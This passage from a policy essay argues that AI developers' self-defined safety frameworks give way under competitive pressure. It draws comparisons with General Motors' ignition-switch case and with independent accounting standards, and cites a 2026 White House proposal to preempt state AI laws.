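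General Motors' engineers faced a similar incentive, since calling the ignition switch a safety defect would have led to an expensive recall. Karnofsky's point is therefore a serious defence of the change. If a label has milder consequences, the people who apply it have less reason to avoid it, and the public may get more honest measurements. But the public also loses the protection that the label was supposed to trigger. It would be better to keep the consequence and have the measurement done by someone who does not lose money if the label applies.

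On this evidence, a company will follow its own definition when that means losing a few weeks or one model, but is much less likely to when the definition could stop its work while its rivals continue. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave roughly that reason when he told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A common rule would remove this excuse. Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards, so no company chooses how to define its own profits.

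In March 2026, by contrast, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. If Congress agreed, American developers could again ignore their own frameworks without breaking any American law written to enforce them.
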